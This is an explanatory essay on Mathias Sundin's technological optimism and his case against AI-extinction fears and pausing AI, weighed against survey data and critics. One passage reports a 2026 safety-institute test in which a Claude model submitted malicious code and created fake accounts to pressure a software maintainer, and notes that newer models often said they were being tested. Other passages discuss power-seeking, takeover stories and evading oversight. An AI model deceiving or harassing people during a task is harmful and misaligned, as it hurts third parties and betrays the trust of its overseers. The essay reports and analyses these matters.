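# Mathias Sundin's case against AI doom fears and for technological optimism

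## Who Mathias Sundin is and why Sundin thinks optimists create progress

Mathias Sundin (born 1978) is a Swedish writer, lecturer and former member of parliament who thinks most people are far too gloomy about technology, particularly artificial intelligence. He founded the Warp Institute, a foundation for people who share that view, and edits Warp News, which publishes optimistic news. Since 2023 he has argued in Swedish and English that fears of human extinction from AI rest on guesses, that pausing AI or regulating it early would do more harm than good, and that what he calls doomsday rhetoric distorts policy. Others, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the mathematician Olle Häggström, have argued the other side.

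An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, and superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans in nearly every field. People who warn of existential risk mostly have superintelligence in mind. Much of what Sundin says about the benefits of AI concerns tools that people already use, so he and they are sometimes talking about different kinds of AI.

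### From Norrköping to Warp News

Sundin first sat in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, as a substitute from May to December 2012, according to the Riksdag's *Mathias Sundin (Lib)*. He represented the Liberal Party for Östergötland County. By 2014 he was deputy mayor of Norrköping, a city in that county, and was running for a full term in the Riksdag.

That campaign made him briefly known abroad. From 10 July 2014 he accepted donations only in bitcoin, and about 30 arrived on the day of the announcement, according to CoinDesk's *Swedish Parliamentary Candidate to Raise Bitcoin-Only Campaign Funds*. The Local reported that he billed himself as the first candidate in the world to do this. He won the seat that September, though bitcoin probably had little to do with it. Sundin credited his more general policies in CoinDesk's *Swedish Politician Elected to Parliament on Bitcoin-Only Donations*,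 and the local campaign had not cost much. His agenda already included opposition to "knee-jerk regulation" of disruptive technologies, nine years before he made a similar case about AI.

Sundin served from 29 September 2014 to 24 September 2018, first on the Committee on the Constitution and then on the Committee on Taxation. In *The Fifth Acceleration*, an autumn 2025 interview on the AIAW Podcast, he said he covered everything in technology policy from space to AI because no one else in politics was interested. Through this work he met entrepreneurs and scientists, whose plans made him optimistic. He was angry that so few people knew how much was improving, and he now calls himself an "angry optimist". He eventually noticed that he was mostly complaining about people who complain, and he decided to leave politics and gather the optimists instead.

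The Warp Institute is the community that came out of this. Warp News began around autumn 2020 as a way to share news within it, and Sundin soon hoped it would also prove to other media that optimistic journalism can pay. It has not fully done so yet. The weekly newsletter is free, and Warp News earns money from paying "premium supporters" and from Sundin's lectures, which also bring in new subscribers. He told the AIAW Podcast that keeping the business going has been hard. Outside investors have helped. Nordic 9's *Warp News raised SEK 2 million in angel investment* reports that this sum came from Johannes Schildt, chief executive of the health company Kry, and Krim Talia of 3T Invest, and mentions a further SEK 1 million at the end of 2020. Nordic 9 also dates Warp to 2016, when Sundin was still in parliament, but Sundin says the institute came after he decided to quit.

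Many of the articles come from WALL-Y, an AI writer that Sundin set up and named after the film robot WALL-E. Sundin picks a press release or another outlet's article, WALL-Y rewrites it, and Sundin edits and publishes the result. A simple news item used to take him about two hours, including translating it into English and finding a picture. The first version of WALL-Y cut that to about 30 minutes, and by 2025 it took 10 to 15. He expects that within a few years the system could turn each item into text, video and podcasts in a hundred languages at very little cost.

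### Why optimists should see more

Warp News is based on the theory that negative news coverage gives people a false picture of where the world is heading, which leads them to fear or dismiss new technology. In this theory, people who know the facts notice opportunities that everyone else has missed, and progress comes from what they build. Sundin calls their outlook fact-based optimism, the view that the data show the world improving and that those who know this are better placed to improve it further.

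Sundin relies for data on Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician famous for his lectures on global statistics, and on the writers Johan Norberg and Steven Pinker. All three have described long-run gains in areas such as income and schooling. Sundin concludes from Rosling that people are worse than ignorant about these gains, because they believe most things are getting worse.

Sundin blames the news media, partly because angry headlines sell and editors can now measure exactly how well. Journalists also learn that their job is to describe problems and scrutinise power. Sundin considers this extremely important in a democracy, but misleading when they scrutinise only one side. He would like reporters to examine campaigning organisations too, because a group formed to fight a large problem has no incentive to announce that the problem has shrunk.

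Sundin says the news has misled him too. Shortly before the interview, he told an audience that the next speaker, the former finance minister Anders Borg, would be much gloomier than he was, since Borg's subject was the world economy. Borg then said that people only think the economy is in trouble because they read newspapers. Sundin pointed out that an investor with the same false impression would put money in the wrong places.

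Bitcoin is Sundin's example of escaping the trap. "At first, I only saw the negative headlines about Bitcoin," he told the Daily Dot's Aaron Sankin in *This politician only accepts Bitcoin—and it’s working*, and he took it for a speculative bubble. Then he read up on it, concluded that it could change the world, and was completely won over when he found he could buy pizza with it. The headlines about speculation were one-sided but not simply wrong. Bitcoin was an excellent bet, since the figures in Sankin's article imply a price of about $640 and it passed $100,000 in December 2024. Sundin's enthusiasm has done much worse as a forecast of how people would pay for things, and Swedes still buy their pizza with cards and phone apps.

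Self-driving cars, another of Sundin's examples, fit the theory better. Someone who hears about every driverless car crash, but not how often human drivers crash over the same distance, cannot tell whether the technology is dangerous. Someone who compares the two crash rates may well see a business opportunity in a technology that others fear.

Spotify is a less clear example of optimists creating progress. Optimists built the company in an industry full of despair about piracy, but Sundin traces Spotify and Skype to the 1990s and early 2000s, when Sweden led the world in the use of personal computers and broadband. By that explanation, the founders' attitude mattered less than the equipment millions of Swedes already had. He could answer that it took optimists to push for computers and broadband, and he now wants a similar push for AI in schools and workplaces.

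Sweden's slow uptake of AI raises a similar doubt. Sundin cited a survey in which 39 percent of Swedes had used generative AI in the past year, against roughly 48 percent in Denmark. He suspects that fear is part of the reason, along with complacency after the earlier successes. He says the organisations he met as a member of the government's AI Commission were not against AI but were waiting for someone to tell them to start, and it is not clear that better news about AI would change that.

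### Five accelerations and a steam engine for the brain

Sundin's book *The Fifth Acceleration*, which came out in Swedish in 2025, sets this theory inside a history of the human species. Progress has always happened, he argues, but on a few occasions it suddenly sped up. He went through them in the AIAW Podcast interview:

1. About three million years ago, before *Homo sapiens*, one of our ancestors had the first idea. Until then there had been only instinct.
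2. About 90,000 years ago, people in Africa lived close enough together for ideas to spread, and they had language to spread them with. Groups began to remember slightly more than they forgot.
3. About 10,000 years ago, people settled down as farmers. Knowledge survived better among neighbours, some people could specialise, and writing followed.
4. Three or four hundred years ago, above all in England, science, democracy and industry combined, and living standards took off after an almost flat line.
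5. Today, machines have learned to handle human language.

Sundin says that each time, people became able to spread more ideas and combine them better. This history is loose. The first entry is conjecture, and England in 1700 let only a small minority of men vote. Most of the rise in ordinary living standards came in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the founding of the Royal Society, the scientific academy to which Sundin gives much of the credit. The broad claim that growth depends on how well ideas circulate is better supported than the dates.

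He draws his social conditions for progress from the English case. People must be free to think and criticise, which he describes as ideas gaining rights. Scientists must work in the open so that others can learn from their results and test them. Democracy protects both practices. His favourite illustration is a Royal Society meeting where someone claimed that a spider could not escape from a ring of powdered unicorn horn. The members asked for a demonstration, and the spider walked straight out.

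The anecdote fits a little awkwardly with the idea that optimists create progress, because the doubters were the useful people in the room. Critics also matter in Sundin's account of industrialisation. Factory work was more reliable than farm work, he says, but dangerous and badly paid, and it improved because workers were free to complain and formed unions. His theory therefore needs critics as well as builders, but he objects to critics who declare a problem unsolvable. When people say that language models are about to hit a wall, he answers that humans will go through it or around it, even if that takes some years.

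In the book, Sundin calls AI a "steam engine for the brain". He advises people to put it to use, because those who used James Watt's engines made more money from steam than Watt did. Since anyone can now instruct a computer in ordinary language, Sundin reasons, some six billion people with an internet connection can do things that used to require a programmer. He points to Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds apps from plain-language requests and whose annual revenue went from nothing to $100 million in eight months. Sundin cannot play an instrument, but with AI he now makes comic songs about the companies that hire him to speak. He is betting that billions of such tiny uses will combine into something new.

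Lovable's revenue is good evidence that people want such tools, but weaker evidence that humanity as a whole is speeding up, because more ideas help only if somebody can sort the good ones from the bad, as the Royal Society did with the spider.

### The centaur, and the quarrel with Andreessen

Sundin's book *The Centaur's Edge* presents AI as a partner for the individual. The centaur is a person and an AI working as a team, an image taken from advanced chess, in which humans play together with computers. The Warp Institute, advertising one of his talks, says that amateurs have beaten grandmasters in such tournaments by being better at using the computers, and that consultants with AI work 25 percent faster and produce work of 40 percent higher quality. The consultancy figures match a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In the same experiment, consultants who used AI got the answer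 wrong more often than those who did not on a task that the researchers had chosen to lie beyond the model's abilities.

Sundin concedes that the chess program on his phone beats the best human players and that computers have outcompeted people at the game "in every way". But he says that chess is more popular than ever, that players have improved by training against machines, and that people will always care what other people do. He adds that robots have been on Mars for years, but that this is nothing compared with the first human setting foot there.

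This is a reasonable answer to the fear that human activity will lose its point. It does not show that centaurs, teams of a person and a machine, will keep their advantage, which lasts only while the person adds something to what the machine would do alone. In ordinary chess that advantage is gone, or nearly gone. In the longer term, Sundin expects people to connect themselves to AI ever more closely, perhaps brain to computer, and so advance along with it. He describes this as part of a possible sixth acceleration. Much of his confidence that machines will not replace people depends on this forecast about technology that does not yet exist.

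The centaur idea is also why Sundin disagrees with Marc Andreessen, the American venture capitalist who published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Sundin praised the essay but rejected the claim in its title. In his theory, people do the saving, not technology. They have better tools than before, but they can still fail. He grants that AI will take over jobs as well as tasks, and that this will sometimes hurt people. The disagreement is smaller than it may sound, since both men want AI to spread fast, but it gives Sundin more to say about what schools, employers and new kinds of political leaders ought to do.

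### Does optimism cause success?

A theory built on Spotify leaves out the companies that failed and were forgotten. Almost everyone who starts a business believes it can work, including the many whose businesses fail. If the founders who succeeded and those who failed were all optimists, optimism cannot explain the difference between them, and success stories alone will make it look far more powerful than it is.

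A more modest version of the argument survives this. Nobody builds what they are sure is impossible, so a society with more optimists will see more attempts and therefore more successes, even if most attempts fail. I find this persuasive for music services and apps, where a failure costs the founders and their investors some money and everyone else can try again. The argument weakens as failures become larger and harder to reverse, and it doesn't help with an existential risk, because there would be no second attempt.

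Sundin complains that ordinary news is often correct but shows only one side, and Warp News is open to the same complaint because it picks out good news. WALL-Y adds to the problem by working from press releases, which usually come from the party with most to gain from a favourable story. Sundin's sources also overlap with the outlet's supporters, since Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch both pay for Warp News and Sundin interviewed both for *The Fifth Acceleration*. None of this makes the articles false, and they may even give a more balanced picture to readers who get plenty of bad news elsewhere, but not to those who rely on Warp News alone.

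Sundin replies by distinguishing fact-based optimism from naive optimism. A naive optimist assumes that things will turn out well, while a fact-based optimist starts from measured trends, accepts that serious problems remain, and believes things improve only if people work for it. He applies this to his own country, Sweden, where past success with computers may have led people to think that such changes "just happen". Rosling made a similar distinction, but rejected the word "optimist" and called himself a "possibilist".

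The distinction helps most where Warp News reports a trend instead of an anecdote. Sundin gives the example of a cheap new electric car. On its own it means little, but battery costs have fallen by more than 90 percent in about 15 years, and the reason is known. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product tends to drop by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This gives readers grounds to expect cheaper cars. Somebody still has to choose which trends to report, and a trend is a guide to the future only while its cause continues. Superintelligence has no such record, so fact-based optimism about it has to rest on analogies with earlier technologies, and Sundin's opponents dispute those analogies.

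## The argument that fears of human extinction from AI lack evidence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no data on accidents involving one. Sundin takes this as a reason to discount the fear of extinction, because without data people can only guess. Those who share the fear have often responded by citing a figure from a survey of AI researchers, which Sundin set out to debunk in 2023.

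### "Half of AI researchers"

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two American critics of the technology industry, claimed in their 2023 presentation *The AI Dilemma* that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent risk that AI will wipe out humanity. Tegmark repeated the claim. In a rebuttal that Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) dates to 9 May 2023, Sundin calls the claim a factoid, meaning an assumption that people present as a fact.

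The claim goes back to a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. Of these, 162 answered the question behind the claim, which was about humans failing to control advanced AI. Half of them put the risk at 10 percent or more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, pointed out that this was 81 people. Sundin compared the 162 with everyone contacted and got 4 percent (162/4,271 is 3.8 percent).

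Only 162 of the 738 respondents, or 22 percent, answered this question, mainly because most of them never saw it. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that more than 90 percent of those who saw any given question answered it. The survey's overall response rate was 17 percent, which is low enough to be a fair complaint.

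Tegmark defended the claim with a different 4 percent figure, the uncertainty in a sample of 162, which he calculated as 50/√162, or 3.9 percentage points. This is the standard error, roughly the typical gap between the share in a random sample and the share in the population. Pollsters usually quote a 95 percent margin of error, which is about twice as wide. Here it is 7.7 points, which gives a range of 42 to 58 percent.

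Neither figure accounts for the people who did not reply. The 162 were a random sample of those who chose to take the survey, who may differ from AI researchers in general. The true share who put the risk at 10 percent or more would be 8.5 percent if everyone who did not reply put it below 10 percent, and 91.5 percent if they all put it at 10 percent or more. A bigger sample would not narrow that range unless a larger share of the people contacted replied.

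Sundin also pointed to a broader question, answered by 559 people, about whether the long-run effects of human-level AI would be good or bad. On average, respondents gave good outcomes a probability of 50 percent and bad ones 31 percent, so he was right that they were more hopeful than fearful. But 48 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, which comes close to confirming the claim Sundin was disputing. Another 25 percent gave such an outcome no chance.

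He had a better case on the wording. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is closer to existential risk than to everybody dying. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Harris, Raskin and Tegmark had also picked the more alarming of two results. Another random group of 149 people answered a more general question about AI causing such an outcome, and their median estimate was only 5 percent.

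### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. It received replies from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those it could reach. Every respondent got the broad question about good and bad outcomes and one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment.

| Outcome | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
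|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same from AI, within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The gap between the medians of 5 and 10 percent overstates how much the answers differed. Many people answer with one of those two round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. In 2023, a difference of four percentage points, between 47 and 51 percent of respondents, was enough to cause this. It is still odd that failure to control AI got the higher median, since it cannot be more probable than the general risk that includes it. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) suggests that this happened because different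 people answered the two questions.

A larger sample doesn't remove non-response bias, but the organisers did more to address it this time. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also compared 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to take part. Few respondents were campaigners, since only about 10 percent had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median risk estimate was still 5 percent.

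That is good evidence against the idea that worried people dominated the survey, but weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they found the whole subject silly. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had such motives, although she doubts the share was that high. If it was, and all of them would have put the risk below 10 percent, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 47 percent in the table would fall to 43 percent.

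By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the more than 4,000 researchers surveyed by University College London were mostly not concerned. This appears to be the survey that Grace compares with her own in the FAQ, where she gives its response rate as 4 percent. If so, the response rate that Sundin wrongly cited against the 2022 survey belongs to a survey that supports him.

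Some results from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers also fit his outlook. Of those asked, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Slightly more respondents said faster progress would make them most optimistic (39 percent) than said slower progress would (35 percent). Yet 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so most did not dismiss the risk.

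Sundin was therefore right to attack the slogan, which presented 81 answers as the view of half the profession. A more careful version of the claim has held up. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers who replied, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent risk of an outcome about as bad as extinction. Techdirt treated the lack of a peer-reviewed publication as a bad sign, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both surveys in October 2025.

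### The Wright brothers and the jumbo jet

Even a perfect survey would only show what researchers believe, and Sundin doubts that they have any basis for their beliefs. He argues that nobody knows how to build AGI, so asking researchers about its dangers is like asking the Wright brothers about the dangers of jumbo jets.

The surveys give him some support. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when AI Impacts asked about every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts are not expert forecasters. They also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while people with a strong record in forecasting put it at 0.38 percent. In the same study, ordinary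 people's estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The complaint has continued since the 2022 survey. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes someone saying of people who give odds of doom, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

Bad forecasts may also understate the risk, though. The 2023 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, so in the 2040s at the earliest. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude on 2 December 2026 that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The experts were wrong by many years on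 this question because they underestimated AI. Anyone who dismisses their views on risk as guesswork has to accept that the risk may be higher than the experts guessed.

Some dangers follow from what a machine is for, so people can foresee them before anyone has designed it. The Wright brothers too could have given a useful warning in 1903. They could not have predicted hijackings or metal fatigue in a pressurised cabin, but they knew that aircraft fall, and that a fall from a greater height with more people on board would kill more of them. In 1908 a passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died when Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration for the US Army.

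The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes an argument of this kind about AI, which AI Impacts put to its respondents:

1. It is very hard to specify human values precisely, so a highly capable AI may pursue goals that differ from ours.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable system will tend to seek both.
3. If its goals leave out something people care about, it may sacrifice that thing entirely to get more of what it was asked for.

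The argument does not depend on how the system works inside. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But the argument may not describe the machines people build. A very capable AI could still behave more like a careful assistant than a system that single-mindedly pursues one goal. Respondents especially doubted the second step. Of the eleven traits AI Impacts asked about, seeking power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not to appear in some leading AI systems by 2043.

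Ignorance of the design may make extinction improbable, or it may only leave the probability unknown. Sundin's March 2024 Quillette article, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, appeared under the reminder that imagining something terrible does not make it happen. This is a sound rule for arbitrary fears, because almost none of the countless imaginable ways for the world to end will happen, and someone who picks one without a reason should expect to be wrong.

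Russell gives a reason, however, so the rule no longer helps much. If Sundin thinks the argument fails, he needs to show which step is wrong. Saying that nobody knows how AGI will work does not do this, because it undermines confidence that AGI will be safe as much as confidence that it will be dangerous. Ignorance supports a wide range of probabilities, including very low ones, and Sundin would need a further argument to rule out the higher ones. Grace adds that governments cannot wait for better numbers, since a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it is already a bet on how large the benefits and harms will be.

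### What the machines of 2026 can do

When Sundin made the comparison in 2023, the jumbo jet was a reasonable stand-in for something remote, but it is less apt now. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Most of this is software work with answers that can be checked, so it does not amount to AGI. Still, researchers can now watch how capable AI agents behave and no longer have to reason about them entirely in the abstract.

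Some AI models have behaved badly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. This counts against the innocent explanation that the model thought it was in an exercise. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

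This is a long way from extinction, and the model was not trying to take over anything. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The incident still bears on Russell's argument, because a capable system deceived and harassed a stranger in the course of a task, even though it could recognise such behaviour as harmful when asked.

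The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, supports Sundin on the danger from today's AI. According to Axios, it concluded that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The claim that current chatbots could wipe out humanity therefore contradicts the best available assessment. But people who worry about extinction are mostly talking about later systems, and METR's measurements suggest that at least the ability to carry out long tasks is improving quickly.

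### The Omega story

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a large company that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The team uses Prometheus to make money from online piecework, then from films and new technology. It uses this wealth and a media empire to gain political influence, and eventually controls the world. Sundin objects that real AI development looks nothing like this, because companies build AI openly and in competition with one another.

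He is largely right about competition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies follow one another closely, and more than a billion people use their AI products. A team that tried to copy the Omegas would have rivals with nearly the same technology, who could notice what it was doing and respond. This makes a takeover by one small group less likely than in the story.

Openness is more doubtful. The model that settled the invariant subspace problem was internal to Anthropic. Another non-public Anthropic model helped the startup Physical Superintelligence prove a long-open conjecture in quantum computing in November 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Outsiders learned about these models from their results, whereas the Omegas kept theirs totally secret. But the public cannot test the strongest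 systems while only the companies and their chosen partners have them. For the Omega story to become more realistic, one company would need to use such a private model to pull far ahead before the others caught up.

Competition also does little to prevent people from losing control of AI altogether. If several companies train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share the same faults, and a company that fears falling behind has less time to find them. Häggström sees the rivalry itself as part of the problem, and calls the development of AI the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the 2020s in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026). In the story, the Omegas keep Prometheus under control and use it to take power themselves. Even if Sundin is right that nothing of the kind will happen, a company could still build a system in full view of its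 competitors and be unable to control it.

Sundin forecast in 2025 that people will keep up with AI by connecting themselves to it, but this does not remove the danger, because they would have to stay in control until the connection exists. Meanwhile, the wider public has learned of the numbers he disputed in 2023. In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off an online panic, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. These are still guesses, as Sundin would say, but many now come from people who build the systems.

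## The arguments against pausing AI and against regulating it early

In the spring of 2023, Sundin opposed that year's best-known proposal for dealing with the risks of AI, which was to stop training the most powerful systems for a few months. That autumn, he also argued against regulation.

### The pause letter and its parody

The Future of Life Institute, led by Tegmark, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that made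 AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI.

The open letter did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that products already on the market could stay there and that the pause concerned a very small number of developers. It suggested drawing the line by the amount of computation used to train a model. But the letter gave no figure, and OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company knew exactly where the line was.

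Sundin and his AI writer WALL-Y answered with an open letter called "Pause AI Doomster Pessimism". They copied the wording of the original letter but asked the pessimists to pause instead of the laboratories. They kept one serious demand in the parody, that developers agree on shared safety protocols. Sundin and the signatories therefore disagreed more about whether developers had to stop while writing such protocols than about whether AI needs them.

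No leading laboratory paused, but some safety protocols appeared anyway. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish theirs. This supports Sundin's case. However, each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so the frameworks fall well short of the joint, audited rules the letter called for. No developer can show that its strongest model is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

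### Would China have caught up?

Sundin made his main objection in the newspaper Aftonbladet in April 2023. He wrote that democratic countries led in AI and that a pause would give "China, Russia and other malicious actors a chance to catch up", according to the summary in FUF's *Week 15* (2023). Häggström, who had signed the pause letter, replied that avoiding disaster would require agreements to slow the pace. He accused Sundin of taking for granted that Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to act responsibly and cooperate. In a blog post about the exchange, *Ett bottennapp i AI-debatten* ("A low point in the AI debate"), Häggström (2023) adds that such rhetoric may fuel a dangerous race.

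The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That was probably right, but only narrowly. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out, the Chinese company Baidu said its new model was just as good, though outsiders were less impressed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A pause that spring might therefore have set the leading American company back less than Sundin feared, and for the same reason it might have achieved less than the signatories hoped.

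Under the pause, a Chinese company behind GPT-4 could have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level, but not beyond, so China could have taken the lead only by refusing to join or by cheating. Sundin had good reason to worry about both, since in 2023 nobody had a tested way to check what was running in another country's data centres.

Häggström was right that Sundin had assumed China was unwilling, but he had not shown that it was willing. Later events are mildly encouraging for Häggström. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the sixteen companies in Seoul. But these promises did not require anyone to stop anything. In July 2026, Häggström noted in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that Anthropic had discussed the case for institutions that could coordinate a slowdown, and that OpenAI had voiced similar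 concerns three days later. Neither company called for a pause.

A lead over China is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. The Future of Life Institute made this point when it wrote that nobody "wins" by launching an uncontrollable system. Anyone who expects AI to stay under human control has a strong reason to want democracies in front, because even AI far short of superintelligence can strengthen an army or a police state. Who builds superintelligence first matters much less to someone who thinks it would escape control. The China argument persuades mainly people who already agree with Sundin about the risk, so it can't settle the dispute about extinction.

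### Pauses that ended and pauses that did not

Sundin also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent, and gives the EU's moratorium on genetically modified crops as an example. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several member states had said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing, much like pausing AI until there are safety protocols. Approvals resumed after the rules were introduced, but European farmers planted hardly any genetically modified crops. The only one they grow commercially is still a type of maize that the EU approved in 1998.

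The example is good, although the moratorium was probably more a symptom than a cause. Even without a formal halt, many European shoppers would not have wanted the food and many governments would not have wanted the crops.

The Future of Life Institute prefers the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on conditions for resuming them. The pause lasted about seven months, and the biotechnology industry grew out of the research that followed. Asilomar was easier, though, because it involved a fairly small community of scientists, with little money at stake, who could test their fears in the laboratory.

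Other parts of the letter support Sundin's worry more than the signatories may have intended. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, and nobody knew how to prove an AI system safe beyond a reasonable doubt, so a pause that depended on such proof could have lasted many years. The institute conceded in its FAQ that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. The letter's examples of technologies that society had already paused include human cloning and changes to the human germline, which most countries with laws on the subject still forbid.

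Later proposals are for much longer delays. The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. These proposals don't show that a pause in 2023 would have lasted longer than planned, but many who want AI to slow down clearly want far more than six months, so Sundin was right to ask what would have ended the pause.

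### What a delay would cost

Sundin's third argument is that a pause would have delayed or prevented benefits such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and research on new antibiotics. The pause letter would not have stopped either, because its signatories wanted to leave small, specialised systems alone. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 specialised processor cores in about 11 days, and GPT-4 took thousands of times more computation, according to outside estimates. Researchers at MIT found the antibiotic candidate halicin in 2020 with a network trained on about 2,300 molecules.

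Sundin could have chosen better examples, such as the model that settled the invariant subspace problem in 2026, which is far more capable than GPT-4. A pause might have delayed it and whatever useful work comes from models like it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes the case more forcefully. It argues that if AI can replace human labour, it may come to drive nearly all economic growth, so halting it would amount to halting technology in general, and it compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880. But a six-month pause on electricity would have done little damage, while a permanent one would have been a disaster, so this argument too depends on how long the pause lasts.

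About 60 million people die every year. As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a six-month pause delays this by the full six months. The pause would then lead to about 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented. That is a very large number of deaths, and about 0.04 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the probability of everyone dying by more than 0.04 percentage points.

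This threshold is low, but nobody has shown that a pause in 2023 would have met it. Chips and training methods would have kept improving during the pause, and companies might have made up for lost time with a larger jump afterwards. That would have reduced both the drawbacks and the benefits of pausing. The calculation also shows why some people who are enthusiastic about AI do not reach Sundin's conclusion. *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Häggström, 2024) translates a Swedish radio talk in which Tegmark said that a controlled superintelligence would quickly find cures for all diseases. He expects at least as much from AI as Sundin does, but wants to slow down to avoid losing those benefits.

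### Deutsch's argument that slowness kills

Sundin takes his most ambitious argument from the physicist David Deutsch. People will always face new problems. Many will be impossible to foresee, and some could end civilisation. Knowledge protects people, if they have the wealth to use it. An asteroid on course for Earth, for example, is deadly only to a civilisation that cannot push it aside. Slowing the growth of knowledge for the sake of safety is therefore the bigger risk, because it leaves a society defenceless for longer.

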